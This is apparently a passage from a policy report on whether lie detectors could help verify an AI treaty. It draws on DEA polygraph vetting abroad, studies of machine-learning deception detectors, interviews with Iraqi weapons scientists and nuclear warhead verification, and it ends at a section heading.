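The DEA generally cannot investigate and arrest drug traffickers abroad on its own, so since 1996 it has supported special police units in other countries and shared intelligence with them. Between 2017 and 2019 its main programme, the Sensitive Investigative Units, operated in 15 countries, including Mexico, Colombia, Thailand and Kenya. Corrupt officers could sell the intelligence to traffickers, so candidates must pass background checks, a drug test and a polygraph. DEA examiners gave 4,894 polygraph tests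 to foreign officials between 2017 and 2022.

The host government consents through a written agreement, which is supposed to set out the unit's mission, its membership and how the DEA will vet people. Examiners ask officers who are candidates for the unit about illegal drug use, involvement with traffickers, attempts to infiltrate the unit, leaks of sensitive information and other crimes. Members must pass again every three years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Headquarters-Based Oversight* (2021) reports that the DEA lengthened the interval from two years because of cost and logistics, and acknowledged that the gap could allow corruption to go unnoticed.

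Foreign officers sometimes make serious admissions to American examiners. The Independent reported that in January 2023 a Central American officer admitted during a vetting test for a unit that he had witnessed or taken part in about 40 potential gross violations of human rights. But he was seeking a place in the unit, and was not revealing a secret that his government had ordered him to protect.

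The DEA had difficulty keeping track of polygraph results. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed 1,507 tests of foreign officials from 2020 to 2023 and found three people serving in units without having passed and three more who were overdue for a test. All three overdue officers failed when the DEA tested them. One officer had served for more than two years after showing signs of deception on questions about infiltrating the unit and serious crimes, because the result had been recorded as a pass. The auditors were checking whether the DEA followed its rules, so their findings do not show how many of these officers were corrupt.

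At least four members of Haiti's unit failed a polygraph. In 2009 the DEA disbanded the unit at the request of the head of the national police, who was overwhelmed by the programme's requirements. In 2016 the DEA signed a funding agreement for another Haitian unit, knowing that its commander was among those who had failed.

The best-documented leaks come from Mexico. Iván Reyes Arzate joined the Mexican unit in 2003 and commanded it from 2008 to 2016. According to the Justice Department, he warned traffickers about American wiretaps and leaked an informant's identity. He also took a $290,000 bribe from a cartel under joint investigation, according to the IRS's *Former Mexican federal police commander pleads guilty to drug-trafficking conspiracy*. A New York court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. It is unclear whether he ever took a polygraph. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General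 criticised the DEA for never trying to find out why its vetting had missed his connections.

He may not have had to take a polygraph as commander. ProPublica's *Who Holds the DEA Accountable When Its Missions Cost Lives* reports that the unit's Mexican supervisors were exempt from vetting, and that DEA agents said Mexico would have closed the programme before letting Americans examine its leaders. Mike Vigil, a former head of the DEA's international operations, likewise said in CFJC Today's *Top Mexican official said to tip drug cartel about probe* that top commanders refused polygraphs and background checks.

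A leak from the Mexican unit may have led to killings. In 2011 the DEA gave the unit information for tracking the phones of two leaders of the Zetas cartel. Within days the cartel found out, and its gunmen attacked the town of Allende in search of the informants. ProPublica linked about 60 deaths and disappearances to the attack, and its law enforcement sources blamed a supervisor in the unit for the leak. The DEA looked into the matter in 2018 and found no clear evidence that the unit was responsible, though by then seven years had passed.

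Vetting supervisors would not have prevented every leak. A DEA agent told ProPublica that a vetted Colombian supervisor passed information to traffickers, who then killed several people cooperating with the Americans. The CIA has had similar trouble with the Mexican military units it vets. Reuters (2025) reported that its vetting methods have included polygraphs, background checks and sometimes surveillance of soldiers' phones and bank accounts. A former commander said three soldiers from one of these units went to jail in the early 2000s for allegedly leaking to cartels.

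Still, the units have helped to catch important traffickers, and the DEA considers a partly reliable partner better than none. A state checking for a covert AI project might not be able to accept partial reliability, because a single missed project could matter more than all the honest answers.

These programmes also show that governments will sometimes let a foreign power polygraph their police and soldiers, which Orlansky had little reason to expect of Moscow. But the conditions were favourable, because the officers wanted the posts, the questions were mostly about criminals whom both governments officially opposed, and the host could end the arrangement, as Mexico ended the DEA's programme in 2022. An AI treaty would require questions about the host government's own secrets, and the people most likely to know the answers would be senior officials like those Mexico refused to submit for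 testing.

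## Machine-learning detectors of human lies

A machine-learning detector learns from examples, whereas a polygraph examiner decides in advance which bodily reactions to look for. Researchers give a program many statements they know or assume to be true or false, and it finds features of the words, voices, faces or brain signals that separate the two groups. They then test it on examples it has not seen.

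Studies published up to late 2026 suggest that programs analysing text are right about 75% of the time when half the statements are lies. Some detectors using eye movements or brain activity have scored above 90%, but they often score much lower on new people, or on people trying to hide what they know.

### Words

Text detectors rely on the idea that invented accounts differ from remembered ones. For example, someone describing a real journey may include more sights and sounds, while a liar may avoid details that others could check. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would score 50%. People do little better than guessing when they rely on intuition, but reach about 70% when they score statements against a checklist.

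More advanced AI did not help much. Language models that researchers trained on examples of lies did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse. The literature search ended in March 2025, so these results do not cover the newest models.

It is also often unclear whether the "lies" in these studies were lies. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers typically told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to do so. The most reused data are genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A program could score well on these by learning how travellers' writing differs from paid workers' writing, without learning anything about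 lying.

Average accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset. Some models fell to chance when the topic changed, such as from false opinions to false intentions, and some verbal signs of lying did not carry over between languages. This matters for a treaty because 82% of the reports used English data, and many of the officials would be speaking Chinese or Russian. Officials also prepare their statements carefully. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a text detector's accuracy dropped to just under half after someone deliberately reworded the statements.

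### Faces, voices and eyes

Adding video and sound has not clearly solved these problems. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a detector that combines images, voice and words. It was right 70% of the time on DOLOS, a collection of clips from a television game show, and beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *SVC 2025* (2025), a competition for audio-visual detectors, focused on performance in unfamiliar settings because earlier work had mostly covered one setting at a time. One difficulty, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), is that the signs of deception vary between individuals and cultures.

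Researchers have some recordings of people lying when the stakes are high, mainly from court hearings. But they usually infer who lied from the court's decision, so they may label a wrongly convicted defendant as a liar.

Eye trackers have produced some of the highest scores. Most of these studies use the concealed-information test, which detects recognition rather than lying. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, had 20 of 39 volunteers in Kraków steal exam questions in a staged crime. All 39 then looked at sets of four pictures, one of which showed a detail of the theft, such as the key. The best program classified 37 of the 39 correctly. A polygraph test classified 30 of 34 correctly, after the examiner excluded five people whose charts suggested they were trying to beat the test. Two other programs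 reached only 64% and 74% on the same eye-tracking data, so the result depended heavily on the choice of program.

*Looking to Deceive* (Milosavljević, Panjevac et al., 2026) reports an experiment in Belgrade that separated knowing about a crime from wanting to hide it. It compared 25 students who knew no details of a staged theft, 25 who had read the details and had no reason to hide them, and 25 who had carried out the theft and were trying to avoid detection. Machine-learning programs distinguished the students who had read the details from those who knew none with up to 92% accuracy. The best program was only 66% accurate at distinguishing the thieves from the students who knew no details, which was not clearly better than guessing.

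Nobody had taught the thieves to control their gaze. The Kraków thieves were also trying to hide what they knew, so the two findings conflict, and both samples are small. The Belgrade result is more worrying for inspectors because a government could coach its witnesses.

### Brain activity

*Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* (Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 27 people wearing a headset that measures electrical activity in the brain. Each person lied in one session and told the truth in another, as instructed. A program trained on other recordings of the same people classified short snippets with 99.94% accuracy. On new people, a similar program classified 66.7% of sessions correctly. Inspectors would be testing new people, because a host state is unlikely to supply recordings of its officials lying for training.

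In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024), 33 participants in a brain scanner chose whether to lie. They saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, who could not see the amounts, and then sent the partner a true or false message about which option would earn the partner more. A program distinguished a person's average brain activity when lying from their average when honest 78.8% of the time. For single messages it scored only 0.566, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

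The researchers then ran a second game with the same payoffs, in which participants could say only which option they preferred their partner to choose. These messages contained no lies, but the program identified the selfish ones 69.7% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from its performance on lies. Much of what it had learned to detect was therefore not lying but something else, perhaps self-interest. When the researchers retrained it to ignore what the two games had in common, some brain regions still helped to predict lies.

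### Lies in the game of Diplomacy

The experiment closest to a real negotiation used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European countries. Players make deals in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 games in which players had marked which of their own messages were lies.

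Their detector looks for offers that are too good to be true. It first converts a message into the moves that it proposes. It then uses part of CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, to estimate how each player would fare. Suppose Austria asks Italy to support an attack and promises help in return. The detector calculates three quantities:

Bait = V_Italy(follow, keep) − V_Italy(own plan, keep)

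Switch = V_Italy(follow, keep) − V_Italy(follow, betray)

Edge = V_Austria(follow, betray) − V_Austria(own plan, betray)

V is a player's estimated future reward. The first word in brackets is what Italy does (follow Austria's proposal or stick to its own plan), and the second is whether Austria keeps its promise. Bait is therefore what Italy gains by accepting if Austria is honest, Switch is what Italy loses if Austria then betrays it, and Edge is what Austria gains by fooling Italy. A small neural network uses these numbers and the wording of the message to classify the message as a lie or not.

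The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 0.95. But it missed the other 61 lies, so its recall (also called sensitivity) was only 0.238. A small language model flagged almost half of the same messages, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct.

A negotiator using this detector should take its flags seriously, but a message it doesn't flag still has about a 6% chance of being a lie, compared with 8% before the test. If only one message in 1,000 were a lie and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

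The detector would probably do worse on the lies that matter most to an AI agreement. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 did not propose a clear move, and a denial such as "we have no undeclared data centre" doesn't propose one either. The detector also needs an estimate of what each side stands to gain. CICERO can calculate this because every piece is visible on the board, but a covert project would be hidden from the other side.

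Its one false alarm was Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany kept the promise, although it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. A detector that partly measures temptation will tend to flag honest states that have a good reason to cheat, and every honest state could have such a reason in a race to build advanced AI.

Precision fell to 0.727 on a second, larger collection of games. These games had no lie labels, so reviewers compared what players proposed with what they later did. This method can count as a liar someone who made a sincere promise and then changed their mind, and a treaty partner would want to know the difference.

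### How a detector changes accusations

Even a mediocre detector can affect how people treat each other. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. After exclusions and quality checks, they kept the statements of 768 people. A program trained on these statements was right 66.9% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but wrongly flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

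The researchers then showed 2,040 other people one statement each, told them that half of all the statements were lies, and paid them a bonus for judging correctly. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Without the program, people accused the writer of lying only 19% of the time and judged no better than chance. When everyone saw the program's prediction, they accused the writer 30% of the time and were right 56% of the time, still well below the program's own accuracy.

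In another group, people could buy the prediction for five pence, and about a third did. When the program told these buyers that a statement was a lie, 85% of them made an accusation, compared with 40% of people who received the same verdict without asking for it. The buyers do not seem to have been unusually suspicious already, because people in a further group who asked for the prediction but were not shown it were not significantly more likely to accuse than anyone else.

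von Schenk and colleagues suggest that negotiators might be among the first to adopt such tools. If so, the governments that choose to use a detector may be the ones most willing to act on it, even though more than a third of this program's lie verdicts were wrong. Diplomats have advisers and a relationship to protect, so they might be more careful than strangers judging weekend plans for a 50p bonus. But they also face domestic critics, who could demand to know why they ignored a warning.

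### Would more data solve the problem?

Detectors might become more accurate with larger and more varied training data, since researchers have so far used small, narrow collections of statements. Loconte and colleagues propose combining these into one large multilingual collection to train a "foundation model of deception", which others could adapt to particular settings. Some evidence supports this approach. Methods that look for a single verbal sign of lying reach only 55 to 60% accuracy, so combining many signs seems to help. Studies using online experiments, which tend to have more data, also reported accuracy 18.5 percentage points higher than studies using offline ones, though the two kinds of study differ in other ways too.

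The available data fall far short of what a treaty would need. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) brings together 41 public datasets containing 387,995 statements. English accounts for 95.5% of the statements, and in more than half of the datasets nobody can verify whether individual statements are true or false. The researchers also asked 82 authors for 88 datasets that they could not find online, and obtained three.

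Sceptics doubt that lying has any general sign that a larger model could learn. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examines whether such a sign exists in text in more than one language. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* repeats the old objection to the polygraph that researchers can measure only the emotion and mental effort that may come with a lie. An official who has rehearsed a false answer for weeks may show little of either.

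The evidence so far fits the sceptics better. Detectors often do well on the people and topics they were trained on and poorly on others, as one would expect if they were learning the quirks of each experiment. Still, some signal remained after Lee and colleagues retrained their program, which is a reason not to rule out a specific sign of lying. Nobody has shown that such a sign would survive coaching.

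### A test for officials

To evaluate detectors more fairly, Loconte and colleagues suggest registering the plan in advance, freezing the finished model, and only then collecting new statements to test it on. To learn whether a detector works on officials speaking for their country, the organisers of such a test could recruit diplomats, military officers and scientists from several countries and question them in their own languages. Assigning some delegations a secret project to deny would let the organisers know for certain who was lying.

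The honest delegations should also have secrets that the imaginary treaty allows them to keep. Otherwise the detector might succeed by detecting secrecy or nervousness instead of lies. Every delegation should have months to prepare and a copy of the detector to practise on, since a real government might obtain one.

People who think more data will make lie detectors reliable would expect a detector trained on other people, topics and languages to stay accurate on these delegations. People who think there is no general sign of lying would expect its accuracy to fall towards chance, or expect it to flag honest people who are keeping secrets about as often as liars.

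The test would have to be large if inspectors planned to use the detector on people chosen at random. Because liars would be rare, the detector, like the polygraph, would need a false positive rate of about one in 1,000 or less. Even if it made no false accusations during the test, the organisers would have to test about 3,000 honest people to be 95% confident that it met this standard. A much smaller test would be enough if inspectors planned to use the detector only on a few people they already suspected.

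Volunteers would still know they were in an exercise, a problem that *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* also raises about brain-imaging studies. No experiment could ethically reproduce the threat of prison that a real witness might face.

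## Interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists, 1991 to 2003

The people UN inspectors questioned in Iraq had far more to fear than any volunteer in an experiment. From 1991 to 1998, and again in the months before the 2003 war, inspectors interviewed scientists and officials about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, often with someone from the Iraqi government in the room. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interrogated its leaders, so it is now fairly clear who had told the truth. Iraqi officials lied about their weapons for years, and when they later told the truth, few people in Washington believed them. Many Iraqi generals sincerely believed there was a secret plan to use weapons that Iraq no longer had.

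### What Iraq hid after the Gulf War

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare its banned weapons and destroy them under supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Inspectors questioned the people who had run the programmes and compared their answers with documents, findings from site visits and records of Iraq's purchases abroad.

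Iraq declared some of its weapons activities and hid others. In 1991 a defector's tip led inspectors to a nuclear weapons programme much larger than the CIA had estimated. Until 1995 Iraq also denied ever having an offensive biological programme. UNSCOM then confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, than its small biotechnology industry could need. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied putting them in weapons.

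The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, the government admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and directed inspectors to a large store of documents on his chicken farm. Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons but kept some missile blueprints and moulds. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made more.

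A reliable lie detector would have been very useful against the denials of a biological weapons programme, and might have exposed the programme years before the evidence about growth medium did. The scientists knew the facts, inspectors could identify at least some of these scientists, and the question was simple.

But inspectors would have had to word their questions carefully. In 1994 a biologist who said that Iraq had never made anthrax for weapons was lying, but could truthfully have said that no anthrax bombs were left. Inspectors who learned only that the biologist was lying about biological weapons would probably have inferred a hidden stockpile. Separate questions about the past and the present would have shown that Iraq was mostly hiding its past weapons work, along with al-Hakam, a production plant it described as an animal feed factory.

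According to a later CIA review described by the Washington Post (2006), Iraq had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present, and had destroyed the records that could have proved it. UNSCOM could not confirm, for example, what had happened to 157 bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and then destroyed. By 2002 the government had little proof to offer except its own people's statements.

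### Private interviews under Resolution 1441

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In November 2002, with the United States threatening to invade, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent them back with stronger powers. It required Iraq to give inspectors unrestricted, private access to anyone they wanted to interview. Inspectors could choose the place, exclude Iraqi observers, and take witnesses and their families abroad. Draft AI agreements propose some similar rights.

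UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, found these rights hard to use. *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (UN News, 2002) reports that at the first interview in December, inspectors questioned a scientist at Baghdad Technical University in a randomly chosen office without cameras or recorders, but he asked for an Iraqi witness to be present. Another scientist, Kadhem Mojbil, refused to go to the inspectors' headquarters at the Canal Hotel. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he told reporters that he was a free man and that the place felt like Guantanamo. He eventually met the inspectors at a different hotel.

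By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). The first took place on 6 February, with a biological weapons scientist whom Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) names as Sinan Abdel Hassan Mohi. Reuters reported on 18 February that UNMOVIC had interviewed only three scientists alone and without a tape recorder. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that 38 people had received requests and ten had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week.

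The IAEA did somewhat better. It interviewed 17 people at places it chose, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war. At first the interviewees refused to come without an Iraqi observer, then they agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped, and in the end two agreed to talk in private and untaped. The agency said most of the interviews helped it considerably to understand what Iraq was doing. Technical experts can learn a good deal from an interview without a lie detector, because they can check whether the details fit together.

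Nobody seems to have gone abroad for an interview. By January 2003 Iraq had more or less ruled this out, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), which cites the Washington Post. Blix said in March that he would soon request such interviews, but the war began first.

Even scientists with no secrets to protect had a reason to refuse private interviews. Blix suggested that they might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike, which a witness or a tape provided. A scientist who spent four hours alone with foreign inspectors could not prove what he had told them, and Saddam's security services were unlikely to take his word for it.

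A lie detector would probably have made these scientists more reluctant to be interviewed. If it had wrongly flagged an honest denial, the inspectors would have suspected a hidden programme, and the government might have blamed the scientist for helping to start a war. Publishing the questions and answers might have protected them from their government, but it would have discouraged anyone who wanted to reveal something.

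### Scientists whose denials were true

In 2002 the CIA recruited Sawsan Alhaddad, an anaesthesiologist in Cleveland, to visit Baghdad and question her brother, who had worked in Iraq's nuclear programme. He was stunned, because the programme had ended a decade earlier. She reported this to the CIA in September, and an operative later told her husband that the agency thought her brother was lying. AP's *Book: CIA ignored info Iraq had no WMD* (2006) summarises this account from a book by the reporter James Risen. Risen wrote that about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists made such trips, and that all of them reported that the programmes had ended. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

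The CIA had some reason for doubt, since Iraq had fooled it before. But a lie detector could have given the brother's answer weight that his word alone did not have. Bayes' rule, this time written in odds, shows how much:

odds of a programme after he passes = odds before × P(pass, if there is a programme) ÷ P(pass, if there is none)

Suppose analysts thought it 90% likely that the programme was running (odds of 9 to 1), and their detector caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers. If the brother was certain to know about any programme, his denial would have a 10% chance of passing if the programme existed and a 95% chance if it didn't. A pass would cut the odds to 9 × 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95 to 1, which is a probability of 49%. If a second scientist like him also passed, the probability would fall to 9%, provided the detector's errors on the two men were independent.

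The analysts might reply that Baghdad could have restarted the programme without telling him. If they thought there was an even chance of that, he would pass more than half the time even with a programme running, and his pass would lower their estimate of the probability that it was running only from 90% to 83%. With a perfect detector, the estimate would fall to 82%. Once analysts doubt that a witness would know about a programme, a better detector hardly helps. They need witnesses who would be harder to leave out, so 30 scientists from different institutes would be much more convincing than 30 from one disbanded team.

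American interrogators used polygraphs in Iraq after the invasion, with poor results. The Washington Times (2003) describes an Iraqi from a weapons programme who identified himself in a picture cut out of a larger photograph. When shown the full photograph, in which he stood among workers at a weapons factory, he denied being in it, and the polygraph did not register the lie. Officials suspected that Iraqi intelligence had trained some of its people to beat the polygraph.

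By then the Americans were holding 34 of Saddam's top aides, and nearly all denied that Iraq had banned weapons. The same newspaper report presented these denials as unhelpful to the case for the war. The denials were apparently true, but a polygraph could not have vindicated the aides, because doubters could say the aides had learned to pass it.

### Generals who believed in a secret plan

Before the war, American intelligence received reports that Iraqi forces would use chemical weapons if the invaders crossed a "red line" around Baghdad. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad* found that the red line was real, but that it was the innermost of several defensive lines in a conventional tactic and had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Iraqi officers had learned the tactic at the British military academy at Sandhurst in the 1950s.

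Many Iraqi generals nevertheless believed that Iraq had a secret plan to use chemical weapons. They knew no details, but past practice made such a plan plausible. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the Special Security Organization, which answered to Saddam's inner circle, used to deliver unmarked chemical shells to the Republican Guard and tell it where to fire them. A commander could therefore have expected to learn of a plan only when the shells arrived. The defence minister, Sultan Hashem, said that chemical weapons never came up in meetings he attended, but he would not rule out that others had discussed them elsewhere. He recalled that many people were shocked when Saddam announced in December 2002 that Iraq had none.

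A lie detector would have made the generals' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical weapons look like knowledge. A general who told inspectors about the weapons would have passed, while one who followed orders and denied having them would have failed because, like Sartre's prisoner, he believed his true statement was a lie. Either result would have looked like evidence of a hidden arsenal. Testing 50 generals would only have made that evidence look stronger, since they all shared the same mistake.

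Inspectors could have reduced the danger by asking the generals what they had seen themselves. For example, a foreign intelligence service reported in March 2003 that an artillery battalion at al-Kut had mustard gas shells, but a senior artillery officer who knew about the unit said it had received none. An informant identified Kamal Mustafa as one of four commanders whom Saddam had authorised to use banned weapons. Mustafa surrendered in May and said he had none. A lie detector could usefully test a statement such as "my unit has no chemical shells", because the commander would normally know whether it was true.

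Someone else could still have had them. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told senators that only Saddam knew all the vital points, according to PBS (2004). But Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, a review of an American military study based on interviews with captured leaders, says that scientists kept promising Saddam new wonder weapons and that even he had some doubt about the truth. If a ruler's subordinates lie to him, testing the ruler may reveal only what they told him.

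Saddam also had a reason to avoid the test. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, he told his American interrogators that Iraq needed some ambiguity about its weapons because it felt vulnerable to its enemies, especially Iran. An honest answer that Iraq had no hidden weapons would have reassured Washington, but it would also have shown Iran that Iraq was weaker than it looked.

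### The ambassador whom Moscow kept in the dark

Iraq's generals made their country look guilty, but in 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, made his look innocent. In early September he assured Attorney General Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The first missiles arrived within days. Moscow had not told Dobrynin about them, and he kept denying they were there until 22 October, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk told him that the Americans had found them. Dobrynin complained in his memoirs that his own government had used him to deceive people.

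Dobrynin believed what he said, so even a perfect lie detector would have passed him. Gerard's scheme would have required everyone who spoke officially for a country to take a truth test. Under it, Dobrynin's result would have given President Kennedy scientific support for a false assurance. A government that expected such tests could routinely send uninformed envoys.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, knew about the missiles when he met Kennedy on 18 October. But he said Soviet aid was meant to help Cuba defend itself, which he may well have believed. A lie detector would have helped only if Kennedy had asked a narrower question, such as whether Cuba had any Soviet missiles that could reach Washington. Kennedy already knew the answer, because an American spy plane had photographed the missile sites four days earlier.

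### Two defectors and their polygraphs

American agencies did test some Iraqis before the war, but these were defectors whom the Iraqi National Congress had brought forward. This exile group, led by Ahmed Chalabi, wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam.

Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, a civil engineer, said that he had visited 20 secret weapons sites. The journalist James Bamford told Democracy Now! (2005) that a CIA polygraph examiner flew to Thailand in December 2001 and questioned al-Haideri for hours in a hotel room. Knight Ridder, an American newspaper group, reported that al-Haideri showed deception, as quoted in The American Conservative's *John Hannah*. The test took place three days before his story appeared on the front page of the New York Times. Bamford also writes in CorpWatch's *The Man Who Sold the War* that the CIA official flew home with charts showing that al-Haideri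 had failed.

Chalabi gave a different account to The Washington Times (2003). He said that the CIA met al-Haideri on 17 December and liked him so much that it took him into its resettlement programme. The accounts agree on the date, and the CIA might have resettled him despite distrusting his test. The evidence that he failed the test comes from journalists, but two of them reported it and Chalabi's account does not directly contradict it.

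The failure had little visible effect. The White House repeated al-Haideri's claim in a background paper in September 2002. The Nation's *NYT* points out that in early 2003 the New York Times quoted intelligence officials as saying he had given them some of their most valuable information. American officials took him to Iraq in early 2004, but he could not identify any weapons sites. The New York Times' *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (2004) concedes that both the newspaper and the administration appeared to have been "taken in".

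A Senate report on the exiles supports a more generous view of "Source One", an anonymous exile who is probably al-Haideri. Orton (2019), in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, points out that Source One told his questioners when he was guessing about weapons sites, and that analysts then passed the guesses around as if he had reported them as fact. But Parry (2015), in *America's Chalabi Legacy*, quotes the same Senate report on the visit to Iraq, where he stood on the spot he had identified as a suspected nuclear site and insisted he had never been there.

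The other defector, an Iraqi major named Mohammad Harith, passed his polygraph. In early 2002 he told the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, about mobile biological laboratories. This seemed to confirm what American agencies had heard from "Curveball", an Iraqi engineer in Germany who later proved to be a fabricator. Harith's questioner suspected that someone had coached him, and in May the agency issued a notice warning others that he might be making things up. *Iraqi Fabricator Passed Polygraph* reports that the notice also warned that he might have been trained to beat a polygraph. The examiner also told the agency that the test had not fully explored parts of his story.

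Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war* recounts that Harith's claim still appeared in the main intelligence estimate that October and that President Bush used it in his State of the Union address in January. Secretary of State Colin Powell also used it at the UN in February. An intelligence official later said the CIA had accepted Harith because he passed the polygraph and his story matched other intelligence. The case for war also included claims from the man who had failed his polygraph.

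### Would governments have listened?

These results could have had so little effect without anyone suppressing them. A CIA analyst who worked on Powell's speech told the Senate that "we lost the thread of concern" about Harith. Bob Drogin, a journalist who wrote a book about Curveball, argues in Harper's *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (2007) that the administration did not need to pick out convenient intelligence, because the CIA supplied it "on a silver platter". If he is right, a detector that the CIA trusted could have changed the advice the White House received, particularly if dozens of Iraqi scientists had passed.

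There is also evidence that better advice would not have been enough. The day before Powell's speech, a CIA official replied by e-mail to a colleague's doubts about Curveball, writing that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said, and that those in power probably had little interest in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The official also wrote that they still owed somebody a warning "in the interest of truth", but there is no sign that anyone gave one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*.

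A government that wanted war could also have cited other grounds. Resolution 1441 required full cooperation, and Security Council members disagreed about which violations could justify force, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* notes. Proof that Iraq had no banned weapons would not have cleared it of obstructing interviews. Some true answers would not have helped Saddam either. Duelfer concluded that he planned to resume developing banned weapons once UN sanctions ended. A reliable detector could therefore have shown that Iraq had no stockpile but confirmed the suspicion that it wanted one.

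The results would probably have mattered more to governments that had not made up their minds. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded despite failing to win enough support in the Security Council for a second resolution, so other members' doubts did not stop them. But Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, also had to win a vote in the House of Commons, which he did by 412 to 149, mainly by arguing that Iraq had not given up its weapons. That vote would have been much harder to win if scientists had passed a test that members of parliament trusted. However, most of the private interviews UNMOVIC managed to hold took place less than three weeks before the vote.

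## Nuclear warhead measurements that both sides can trust

Rival governments would use a lie detector only if both trusted it to give true results and protect their secrets. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, because an instrument that can confirm that a warhead is real can usually also reveal how it is made. They have found good ways to protect the secrets but have had more trouble proving that no one has rigged the equipment.

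### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each visited the other's bases to check. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, watching every truck that left.

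Inspectors mostly needed to count missiles, but in one case they had to measure warheads. The Soviet Union planned to move SS-25 missiles, which the treaty allowed, into bases that had held the banned SS-20. Both travelled in sealed canisters, so an SS-25 canister could have hidden an SS-20. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried only one, they gave off different patterns of neutrons.

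FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how the two sides used this difference. In 1989 an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Inspectors compared later readings with these benchmarks, and if one differed by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister, chosen at random, opened whatever its reading.

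Under the treaty, the hosts examined inspection equipment whenever it entered the country, and it stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. Someone from each side signed every measurement. The hosts took any photographs with the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print.

Even this simple neutron detector took time to agree on. The United States finished developing it only after signing the treaty, and the Soviet Union then had to approve it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991).

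### Why a warhead is harder to confirm

A state that has promised to dismantle a warhead could hand over a convincing fake and hide the real one, so inspectors need to know that the object they are shown is genuine. They can't open it to check, as they could with a missile canister, because its design is secret. Persbo and Bjorningstad conclude that inspectors will have to accept some uncertainty, since they may be unable to prove their assessment correct without looking inside.

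No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another party (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). The methods below come from prototypes, exercises and laboratory tests.

### How an information barrier works

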